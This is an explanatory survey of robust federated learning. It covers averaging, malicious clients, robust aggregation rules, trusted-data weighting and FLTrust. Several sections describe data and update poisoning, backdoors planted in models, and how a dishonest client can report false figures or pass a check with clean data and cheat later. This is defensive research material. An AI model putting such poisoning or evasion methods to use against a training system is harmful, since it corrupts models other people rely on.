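# Ensembles of untrusted data sources in robust federated learning

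## Federated learning, untrusted clients and the aggregation step

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the clients' results into a shared model. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, give next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard as an example already in use.

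The server has to take the clients' contributions largely on trust, and a client with faulty, unsuitable or falsified data can spoil the model for everyone. One family of defences treats the clients as an ensemble, a collection of imperfect predictors whose combined answer is better than most of their individual answers. The server obtains several models instead of one and lets them vote on each new input, in the hope that the reliable ones outvote the rest. The vote still combines contributions from unvetted clients, so an ensemble moves the aggregation step (the step that turns many contributions into one result) from training to prediction but does not remove it. The benefit of moving it depends on what goes wrong when the server aggregates during training.

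### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the name and the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$.
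2. Each of these clients splits its own data into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. It may go through its data several times.
3. The client sends back its new parameters, $w^k_{t+1}$, or (it comes to the same thing) the difference between these and the ones it received. That difference is the client's update.
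4. The server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total across the participating clients. The server then starts the next round from $w_{t+1}$.

McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognize digits, using separate sets of 600 examples, and averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged model had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original model when both had started from the same parameters, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random ones. The server therefore begins every round by sending all clients the same model, because update aggregation, the combining of their updates into one shared model, depends on that common start.

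### What the server cannot see

Federated learning is designed to keep the training data on the clients. Photos and typed text (passwords included) are private, hospitals and banks may be under legal constraints, and there may be too much data to upload. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes the server as having neither access to the clients' data nor control over them.

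The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot look for wrong labels or check that a client computed its update from real data. Ordinary bugs are also hard to find. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that if a phone's software inverts the pixels of every image before training, nothing on the server reveals this directly. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the average of the updates, not any individual update. This protects privacy but makes it hard to compare updates and find outliers.

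### Noisy, irrelevant and malicious sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, start from the observation that outside data differ in quality, reliability and relevance. Their term "sources" covers websites and crowdsourcing platforms as well as clients. A noisy source holds relevant data with errors, such as careless labels from crowd workers. An irrelevant source may contain no errors; for example, its photographs of houses may be correctly labelled but come from a part of the world where houses look different from those the model will be applied to.

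A malicious client, unlike one that fails honestly, chooses its errors. It may send anything, know which aggregation rule the server uses, and work with other clients. Researchers also call such clients Byzantine, after a classical problem in distributed computing. An attacker can take over existing clients or register fake ones. Honest failures do less damage individually but are probably more common, and according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, defences built for the worst case also work against them. Defences built only for honest failures do not necessarily work against malicious clients.

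Attackers have two main aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs, such as classifying green cars or cars with a particular stripe as birds, and leaves its other answers intact. A server that tests its model on ordinary images will detect the first attack but may well miss the second, since overall accuracy hardly changes.

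There are also two main routes of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client's software then trains on it correctly. In update poisoning, the attacker changes what the client sends. Update poisoning is at least as powerful, because an attacker who controls the updates can directly send any update that poisoned data would produce. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) ranks attackers by capability. The weakest can only alter a dataset before training starts, a stronger one can alter it in every round after reading the current model, and a still stronger one can replace the training procedure altogether.

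It is less clear whether update poisoning is strictly more powerful. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectured that it is but reported no known proof. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, then proved that every gradient attack has an equivalent data poisoning attack in a broad class of personalised federated learning systems. In these systems, clients get their own models, and enough honest data are guaranteed to lead, probably, to an approximately correct model. This result somewhat weakens the objection that the Byzantine attacker is unrealistically strong. Planting bad data is also easier than rewriting software, so data poisoning may come from many more clients, even though it looks like the weaker attack.

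### One client in ten

Suppose the model has a single parameter, and ten clients with equally large datasets each send the server one number to average. Nine clients are honest and send 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, which add up to 9 and average 1.0. The tenth can make the server's average equal any target $U$ by sending $10U - 9$. For example, it can send −59 to make the average −5, or 991 to make it 100.

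Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Let the server combine the clients' vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by any fixed linear formula

$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$$

in which no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. If client $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

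and the result is $U$. That is the whole proof. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets, as FedAvg does, only changes the $\lambda_i$, and adding more honest clients only makes the malicious number larger.

The attacker can hit $U$ exactly only if it knows what the other clients have sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that knowledge, it can still drag the average as far as it likes by sending an enormous value. A −59 among numbers close to 1 is easy to spot, but a server that discards it is no longer taking a linear average. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, also note that a few malicious machines can do significant damage with moderate values that are hard to detect.

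### Rules that limit the pull of outliers

The natural fix is to replace the average with something harder to move. A first idea is to pick the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this withstands one malicious client but fails against two. Suppose eight honest clients send numbers near 1 that add up to 8, while one attacker sends −908 and another sends −100. The ten numbers add up to −1000, so their mean is −100, the same number the second attacker sent. Since the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, the server picks −100.

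Blanchard and colleagues instead propose Krum, a rule that ignores far-away vectors. To protect against $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, the server scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the single vector with the lowest score. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with ten clients it covers at most three malicious ones. It also assumes that the honest vectors are drawn independently from one distribution, whose spread is small compared with the length of the true gradient.

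Yin and colleagues analyse two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fixed fraction β from each end, and averages the rest. β has to be large enough, because if the server trims one value at each end and two clients both send −59, one −59 stays in the average.

The geometric median treats each client's vector as a whole. It is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the clients' vectors,

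$$\sum_k a_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert ,$$

where $a_k$ is the weight of client $k$. The distances are not squared (squaring them would give back the mean), so a remote vector pulls no harder than a near one. For single numbers this is the ordinary median. With an even count of equally weighted numbers, any point between the middle two will do, and the table below takes the midpoint. It also shows what the tenth client from the earlier example can achieve, with one value trimmed at each end.

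| Rule | Tenth client sends −59 | Tenth client sends 991 | Results within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5 | 100 | any number |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

The malicious client still has some influence, but the honest values now bound it. The geometric median withstands corruption of any share below half the total weight, though the guarantee that Pillutla and colleagues use weakens as that share grows. If a share θ of the weight is corrupt, the result is at most $2(1-θ)/(1-2θ)$ times as far from the right answer as the farthest honest vector. That factor is 2.25 at θ = 0.1 and 6 at θ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as θ approaches one half.

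Nor can a cleverer rule remove the influence entirely. For a standard class of well-behaved problems (strongly convex ones), Yin and colleagues show that every method has an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $b$ is the malicious fraction, $m$ the number of examples per client and $n$ the number of clients. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term and leaves the first where it was.

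All these rules depend on comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this problem by computing an approximate geometric median from repeated secure averages, which takes three times as much communication as plain averaging. Their scheme assumes that clients at least follow the aggregation protocol. Limiting influence in a single round also does not ensure a safe model after hundreds of rounds, and attackers have found ways to defeat each of these rules in practice.

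### When honest clients differ

The proofs for Krum and for the two coordinate-wise rules assume that honest clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients' data seldom are, and such data are called non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists several ways client data can differ. Clients may hold different classes, since kangaroos, for example, are found only in Australia and in zoos. The same class may also look different from client to client, as when parked cars are covered in snow. Clients may label the same thing differently, for example when judging the sentiment of a sentence. Some clients also hold far more data than others.

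Experiments mostly simulate the first of these, unequal classes, with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions that add up to one. The experimenter draws a set of class proportions for each client and distributes the data accordingly. Lowering the distribution's parameter, α, makes clients differ more. As α grows without limit, all clients get the same mixture, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*).

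The experiments split the CIFAR-10 image collection, which has ten classes, among 100 clients, none of them malicious. Training on the pooled data gave an accuracy of 86.0%. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as each client's data approached a single class. In the same setting, accuracy stayed above 75% when the server carried over part of the updates from earlier rounds, recovering much of the lost accuracy.

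The same α can mean quite different degrees of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, so each of ten equal classes gets α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, gives each class the full α. With ten classes, its α = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to α = 5 in Hsu and colleagues' version.

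Robust aggregation has trouble telling an honest client with unusual data from an attacker. Suppose the tenth client in the earlier ten-number example is honest, is the only one with images of some rare disease, and sends 6. The plain average is 1.5, which is the desirable result here. The median is 1.05 and the trimmed mean is 1.1, the same as if the client had sent 991, so almost all of its information about the disease is lost. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing robust aggregation rules, gives this as a main reason why such rules work less well in practice. The library includes methods that pull the honest updates closer together before applying the robust rule.

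### Weights, updates or predictions

A server can deal with untrusted sources at three points, and each comes with its own assumption about who or what is reliable.

The earliest is the weight that each source's data get in training. Konstantinov and Lampert set these weights by comparing every source with a small reference dataset that the server trusts. Although a weighted sum is linear, the impossibility result does not rule this out, because it concerns fixed, nonzero weights. Blanchard and colleagues note that giving the malicious client zero weight would cancel its effect if the server could identify that client, which the reference data are meant to make possible. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore need no assumption about how many sources are corrupt, whereas the robust rules generally need an honest majority. Their method depends instead on the reference data being trustworthy and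 resembling the cases the model will face.

Robust aggregation needs no trusted data, but most clients must be honest, and the honest clients must be similar enough that an outlier is usually dishonest.

The last possibility is prediction aggregation, where the server keeps several models and combines their outputs on each input. In a vote, each model counts only once, whereas a single extreme update can greatly shift an average. If seven models out of ten label an image "cat" and three label it "dog", one malicious model among the seven can at most change the vote to 6–4. The models also do not need a common starting point, because the server never averages their parameters. Cao and colleagues train many models, each on a random subset of the clients, and use the gap in the vote to certify that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change the answer.

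If a subset of clients trains with plain FedAvg, one malicious member can steer that group's model arbitrarily, and a client that belongs to many groups can corrupt many votes. The ensemble still needs an honest majority, but of models, with a large enough lead to outweigh the corrupted votes. Similarity among honest clients also matters, because a model trained without any examples of kangaroos will not vote for that label, even if all its clients are honest.

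## Weighting each source by how well it matches trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert turn each source's distance from the reference dataset into a weight. The server then trains a single model on all the data, counting the model's errors on each source's data in proportion to that source's weight, so a source with weight zero has no effect on training.

### Discrepancy

The target distribution $\mathcal{D}_T$ describes the cases the finished model will face, and the reference dataset is a sample from it. Source $i$ draws its data from its own distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$. Let $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_i(h)$ be the expected loss of a model $h$ on each, where the loss is any bounded measure of how wrong a prediction is. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, the expected loss is simply the error rate, and the examples below use this version. The discrepancy is the largest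 gap in loss that any model in the chosen class $\mathcal{H}$ shows between the source and the target:

$$d_i = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\varepsilon_i(h) - \varepsilon_T(h)\big|$$

Suppose a hospital has swapped "ill" and "healthy" throughout its records. A model that is wrong on 10% of the target data is wrong on 90% of these records, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. A hospital with a different scanner may have a discrepancy near zero, provided that each model in the class has about the same error rate on its data as on the target. General-purpose statistical distances also count differences that affect no model in the class, and most of these distances are hard to estimate from limited data.

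For yes-or-no questions, the server can estimate the discrepancy by training a classifier. It flips every label in the source's data, combines the result with the reference dataset, giving the two equal weight, and looks for the model with the fewest errors on the mixture. A model with few errors is right about most of the reference data and wrong about most of the source's original labels, so the discrepancy is large. The estimate is 1 minus the sum of the model's error rates on the flipped data and the reference data. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so Konstantinov and Lampert minimise a squared error instead.

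The estimate is only useful if the model class is fairly simple. A class flexible enough to fit any labelling of the merged data would give a discrepancy of 1 for every source, honest or not. Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments use linear classifiers on precomputed features.

### From an error bound to weights

Let the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ be non-negative and add up to one (they have nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter α), and let $\hat h_\alpha$ be the model with the lowest weighted loss on the sources' data. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

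$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h_\alpha) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + 4\sum_i \alpha_i \mathcal{R}_i + 2\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + 6\sqrt{\frac{M^2\log(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ is the loss of the best model in the class. No choice of weights can improve on it.
- $\mathcal{R}_i$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise on source $i$'s data. It is the price of a flexible class.
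- The third term is the weighted average of the discrepancies, doubled. It is the price of training on the wrong kind of data.
- The last term is the price of having limited data. $M$ is the largest possible loss and $m_i$ the number of examples from source $i$. With $N$ sources of $m$ examples each and equal weights, the final square root is $1/\sqrt{Nm}$. With all the weight on one source it is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

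The third term favours using only the best source, while the fourth favours using all of them. Konstantinov and Lampert choose the weights by trading these two off and ignoring the rest:

$$\min_\alpha \; \sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

They leave out the complexity term because they expect it to depend little on the weights. This is reasonable when sources are of similar size, as in all their experiments, but the usual upper bounds on $\mathcal{R}_i$ shrink as a source's dataset grows.

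Calculus shows that the solution has a cutoff $\nu$. Sources with a discrepancy above $\nu$ get no weight, and each source below it gets a weight proportional to $m_i(\nu - d_i)$. The cutoff is chosen so that $\sum_i m_i(\nu - d_i)^2$, summed over the sources below it, equals $\lambda^2$.

Suppose three hospitals have 100 records each. A and B are honest, with discrepancies of 0.1 and 0.2, and C has corrupted records and a discrepancy of 0.6. For λ = 5 the cutoff is 0.5, because $100 \times (0.4^2 + 0.3^2) = 25 = \lambda^2$. A and B therefore share the weight in the ratio 4 to 3, and C gets none.

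| λ | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| growing without limit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference data. If the reference dataset is one of the sources, this amounts to training on it alone. As λ grows without limit, each source's weight becomes proportional to the size of its dataset, which is equivalent to merging all the datasets. Source C starts to receive weight once λ exceeds about 6.4.

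More data does not help C below that point. With 10,000 records instead of 100, it would still get no weight at λ = 5, whereas weighting by dataset size would give it 98%. The server also uses the reference dataset to choose λ by cross-validation. It tries several values and keeps the one whose models do best on held-out parts of that dataset.

### Private data and false reports

The server needs only the numbers $d_i$ and $m_i$ to set the weights, and it can get them without seeing the sources' data. If the server can share the reference dataset, each source computes its own discrepancy and sends back one number. If it cannot, the server searches for the model with the largest gap, and at each step the source sends it a gradient computed on a small batch of the source's data. Ordinary federated training can then use these weights.

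A source that computes its own discrepancy can report a false value. If hospital C reports a discrepancy of 0 instead of 0.6, the weights at λ = 5 become 0.33 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.45 for C. If C also claims to have 10,000 records, it gets all the weight.

Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation in trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, to ensure that the source performs it correctly. This does not guarantee that the input is genuine. C could submit a copy of the reference dataset, obtain a correctly computed discrepancy of zero, and then train on other data. If the server keeps the reference data private, C cannot do this, but it can still answer the server's queries from clean records and use corrupted ones later. The method therefore suits sources that have bad data but follow the protocol, and a Byzantine client can get around it.

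An attacker can also follow the protocol and alter very little of its data. If a source changes a fraction $p$ of its examples, any model's error rate on its data changes by at most $p$, and so does the discrepancy. If Hospital A planted a backdoor in 5% of its records, its discrepancy would rise from 0.1 to at most 0.15, well below the cutoff.

### Reviews and animal photographs

Konstantinov and Lampert compare discrepancy weights with two simple strategies, training on the reference dataset alone and merging all the data. They also test ensembles of linear models, one trained on each source. They combine these models by taking the geometric or coordinate-wise median of their parameters, or the median of their predicted probabilities. Taking the median of the predicted probabilities is a form of prediction aggregation, so the experiments compare it directly with weighting sources.

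The first task is to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each of 957 products takes a turn as the target, with 100 of its reviews as reference data and 500 for testing. The other products contribute 100 reviews each.

| Method | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy weights | 0.289 |
| Merged data, each source standardised first | 0.298 |
| Reference data only | 0.301 |
| All data merged | 0.312 |
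| Median of predicted probabilities | 0.325 |
| Geometric median of the models | 0.329 |
| Coordinate-wise median of the models | 0.329 |

Weighting the sources gives the lowest error, but the gain is small. Using 95,600 outside reviews this way lowers the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with using none. No source here is malicious, but many are about the wrong product. All three ensembles do worse than ignoring the outside data, presumably because the median of many products' models suits a typical product rather than the one in question.

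In the second task, models predict which of 85 attributes, such as being black, apply to an animal in a photograph, with each attribute tested separately. Konstantinov and Lampert split 30,000 images into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as clean reference data, and corrupted some of the other 59 in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels, blurring the images or giving every image the same label. They made 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted groups (85 attributes times six corruptions), each averaged over 100 runs. The table shows how often discrepancy weights did clearly better, meaning that their mean error was lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

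| Compared with | 10 of 59 corrupted | 30 of 59 | 50 of 59 | 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data only | 505 | 487 | 442 | 0 |
| All data merged | 115 | 370 | 468 | 484 |
| Median of predicted probabilities | 47 | 336 | 504 | 499 |
| Geometric median of the models | 32 | 338 | 504 | 497 |

Nearly all the other comparisons were ties, and discrepancy weights did clearly worse only once, against a baseline that the table leaves out. The ensembles do well when few sources are corrupted but fall behind once half are, the point at which any median can break down. Discrepancy weights do not need a majority of good sources, and when all 59 sources are bad, they do as well as training on the reference data alone.

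The advantage disappears when the corruption is mild. When only 20% of the images in each corrupted source were altered, weighting clearly beat merged training in at most 2 of 510 comparisons, however many sources were corrupted. None of the six types of corruption tested was a backdoor or was designed to evade the weighting.

### Scoring each update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data during training instead of before it. The server keeps a small clean "root dataset", by default 100 examples, and in every round computes an update $g_0$ from it just as a client would. It then does three things with each client's update $g_i$:

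1. It computes the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The client's trust score is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
2. It rescales $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. One attacker sends (−50, 0), which points the wrong way and scores zero. Another sends (300, −400). Rescaling shrinks this to (0.6, −0.8), and its score is 0.6. The result is

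$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\ -0.8)}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx (0.71,\ 0)$$

The model still moves in the direction the server treats as correct, and the attackers gained nothing by sending huge numbers. But the second attacker cancelled the honest client's entire contribution to the second parameter, about which the root data gave no information.

In FLTrust, the server scores the same update it is about to use, so a client gains nothing by reporting a false score or by passing a test with clean data and cheating afterwards. This fixes the main weakness of Konstantinov and Lampert's scheme. Some voting schemes also train their models with FLTrust.

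Cao, Fang and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, its error rate without an attack was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for FedAvg. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was at most 0.20 under five attacks, including one designed specifically against it. A backdoor that worked every time against FedAvg worked 2% of the time against FLTrust. Under the attack designed against it, FLTrust's error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

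The clients' data still improve accuracy. On a version of the MNIST digits split unevenly among clients, a server that trained only on its 100 root examples had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. Removing FLTrust's rule that turns negative scores into zeros raised the error to 0.28 without an attack and to at least 0.90 under every attack tested.

The distance between the trained model and the best one also provably stays bounded for any number of malicious clients, provided that the problem is strongly convex and the clients' data and the root data all come from one distribution. The error that remains after long training grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. A neural network has far more than 100 parameters, so the proof does little to explain why 100 examples suffice in the experiments.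 The bound also doesn't improve with the number of honest clients.

### How good the trusted data must be

FLTrust also depends on clean reference data. Cao, Fang and colleagues argue that a company can afford to collect 100 clean examples, for instance by having employees type on the keyboard app or paying people to label digits. The size of the reference set seems to be the lesser problem, since 100 examples were enough on the unevenly split digits and 500 helped only slightly more.

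Bias in the root dataset matters more. The experiments tested it by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. Both datasets have ten classes, so a share of 0.1 is unbiased and an error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing.

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | Uneven MNIST, no attack | Uneven MNIST, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
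| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates a fair amount of bias in its root dataset. The bias is dangerous when training looks normal until someone attacks, as with CIFAR-10 at a bias of 0.6 and the digits at 0.8. In these cases, a trial run without attackers would reveal little wrong with the root dataset.

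*XFED* (2026) repeated the bias test for FLTrust on another dataset, Purchase, with 20% of clients malicious. More bias again lowered accuracy without an attack and increased the damage from one. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) examined a related rule, BR-DRAG, which also takes a reference direction from trusted data. The root datasets for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, held 2,000 to 6,000 images, so what counts as a small root dataset depends on the task. Contaminating up to 10% of a 3,000-image root dataset slowed or worsened training because it made the reference direction less accurate.

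The most favourable recent result comes from *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026). With 60% of clients flipping their labels and 1,500 trusted images, federated training reached an accuracy of 0.913, while training on the trusted images alone reached at most 0.609. Training slowed but did not stop when the trusted images looked different from the clients' images. However, the honest clients' data were IID, and label flipping is a fairly crude attack.

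Real root data will seldom match the clients' data so closely. Employees, for example, type somewhat differently from the public, and a server that could easily collect a representative sample would need federated learning less. *FL-OA* (2026) objects that needing a clean dataset on the server limits these methods in practice. It adds that a mismatch pulls the server's update away from the honest ones, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. If an outside auditor holds the dataset, the server does not have to, but the mismatch remains.

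### Using the clients' losses instead

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, drop the reference dataset. They keep much of Konstantinov and Lampert's formula but put each client's training loss $\hat L_i$, its average loss under the current shared model, in place of the discrepancy. The weights come out as

$$\alpha_i = \frac{m_i}{M_p}\left[1 + \frac{M_p(\bar L_p - \hat L_i)}{\lambda}\right]_+$$

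where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The server sorts the clients by loss, and $p$ is the number that end up with a positive weight. $M_p$ is the number of examples these clients hold and $\bar L_p$ their average loss. A client whose loss is far above that average gets no weight.

The group of clients that the current model fits best takes the place of the trusted data. For this group to be honest, there must be enough honest clients to shape the model, and the model must fit the corrupted clients worse. Li and colleagues assume the second condition. They also assume that corrupted clients do not collude, which rules out a group that pulls the model towards its own data and so lowers its own losses. An honest client with unusual cases may well have a high loss too, and it then loses its influence on the model.

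The clients compute and report these losses themselves. In an example with ten clients that hold equal amounts of data, seven are honest and have a loss of 0.5, and three are corrupted and have a loss of 4.5. If λ equals the total number of training examples, as Li and colleagues set it for corrupted data, each honest client gets a weight of 1/7 and the corrupted clients get zero. If one corrupted client instead reports a loss of zero, its weight rises to 0.17 and each honest client's weight falls to 0.12.

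The method works well when clients report truthfully. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where half of the 100 clients had randomly shuffled labels, it reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for FedAvg and 40.3% for the geometric median. On handwritten characters from 1,039 writers, whose data differ naturally, the corresponding figures were 81.4%, 39.7% and 52.0%. When the corruption was noise in the CIFAR-10 images, all three methods did about equally well.

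Li and colleagues set λ 10,000 times higher for the runs without corruption, which makes the weights nearly identical to FedAvg's. This favors the method in the comparison, because a server could only choose λ this way if it knew in advance whether it had corrupted clients.

### Corrupted sources and corrupted examples

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) states the exact conditions under which an honest majority can also replace trusted data in theory. A class of models is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner with enough data can get as close as desired to the best model in the class, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

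In their setting, each of $N$ sources has $m$ examples, all drawn from the same distribution. An adversary that knows the distribution and the learning algorithm sees all the data, then replaces the datasets of a fraction $b$ of the sources with arbitrary data. In the stronger of two versions, it can also choose which sources to corrupt after seeing the data. This adversary is more powerful than the one in Konstantinov and Lampert's analysis, which can only change the distribution a source draws from.

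The result covers every class with uniform convergence, meaning that with enough data the measured loss of all its models comes close to their true loss at once. Let $s(m)$ be the largest such gap to expect with $m$ examples. If $b$ is below one half, there is a learner whose loss exceeds that of the best model by at most

$$2\,s\big((1-b)Nm\big) + 6b\,s(m)$$

(leaving out the dependence on the required probability). Both terms go to zero as $m$ grows, even if $N$ stays fixed. A learner can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best model without a reference dataset, even if, say, 40% of its sources are adversarial.

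Konstantinov and colleagues contrast their result with one by Bshouty and colleagues from 2002, in which the adversary may alter a fraction $b$ of the examples in a single dataset. Even when a perfect yes-or-no classifier exists, no algorithm can then achieve an error below $2b$ with a probability above one half, however much data it has. Altering 10% of the examples thus leaves an error of 20% that more data cannot remove, whereas more data can remove the error caused by corrupting 10% of the sources.

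The difference comes from knowing which examples came from the same source. When each source has plenty of data, the honest ones give nearly the same loss for any model. A corrupted source either agrees with them and does little harm, or stands out from the majority. Pooling the data discards this information, and Konstantinov and colleagues prove that applying a robust training method to the pooled data cannot achieve the same guarantee.

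As in the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, the amount of data per source matters more than the number of sources, so ten hospitals with large archives are in a much better position than a million phones with a few dozen examples each. Suppose $s(m)$ is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it is for many common classes up to constants and logarithms, and a fifth of the sources are corrupt. With 10 sources of 100 examples each, the bound is 0.19. Having 100 times as many examples per source lowers it to 0.019, while having 100 times as many sources lowers it only to 0.127. A matching lower bound shows that every learner faces this limitation. With $m$ fixed, the adversary can always keep the learner away from the best model, no matter how many sources join.

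All of this requires the honest sources to share one distribution. Konstantinov and colleagues discuss 2018 work by Qiao on honest sources that share a labeling rule but have different input distributions. According to that work, one can still learn a good model for each source despite the corrupted ones, but not a single model that works for all of them.

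## Robust averaging of model updates and the attacks that defeat it

A server without trusted data can still use a robust rule such as the median, which does not need to identify the malicious clients. The rule guarantees only that the result will be near the average of the honest clients' updates. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how near the result is, and on whether a model with nearly the right parameters also makes the right predictions.

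### Closeness to the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turn this promise into a definition that covers most of the common rules. Suppose $n$ clients send the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and at most $f$ of the clients are malicious. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients satisfies

$$\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\big\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big\|x_i-\bar x_S\big\|^2$$

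where $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. If $S$ is the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the rule. The right side is $\kappa$ times the honest spread, meaning the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their own average. The inequality has to hold for every group of this size because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

If the honest clients all send the same vector, their spread is zero and the rule must return that vector, whatever the others send. If the honest clients differ, some error is unavoidable. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest clients agree on 0 and the rule must return 0. But if that client is honest and one of the other nine is malicious, the honest average is 1/9 and the honest spread is 8/81. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 1/81, an eighth of the spread. In general,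 no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/8 here.

The table applies Allouah and colleagues' formulas to 100 clients. The formulas leave out numerical constants, so only the pattern matters.

| Rule | 1 malicious client | 10 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | 1.01 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |

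The trimmed mean is close to the limit when there are few attackers. For the other rules, $\kappa$ stays at about 1 even with a single attacker. The reason is clearest for Krum, which returns one client's vector, because a typical honest client's vector is about one spread away from the average.

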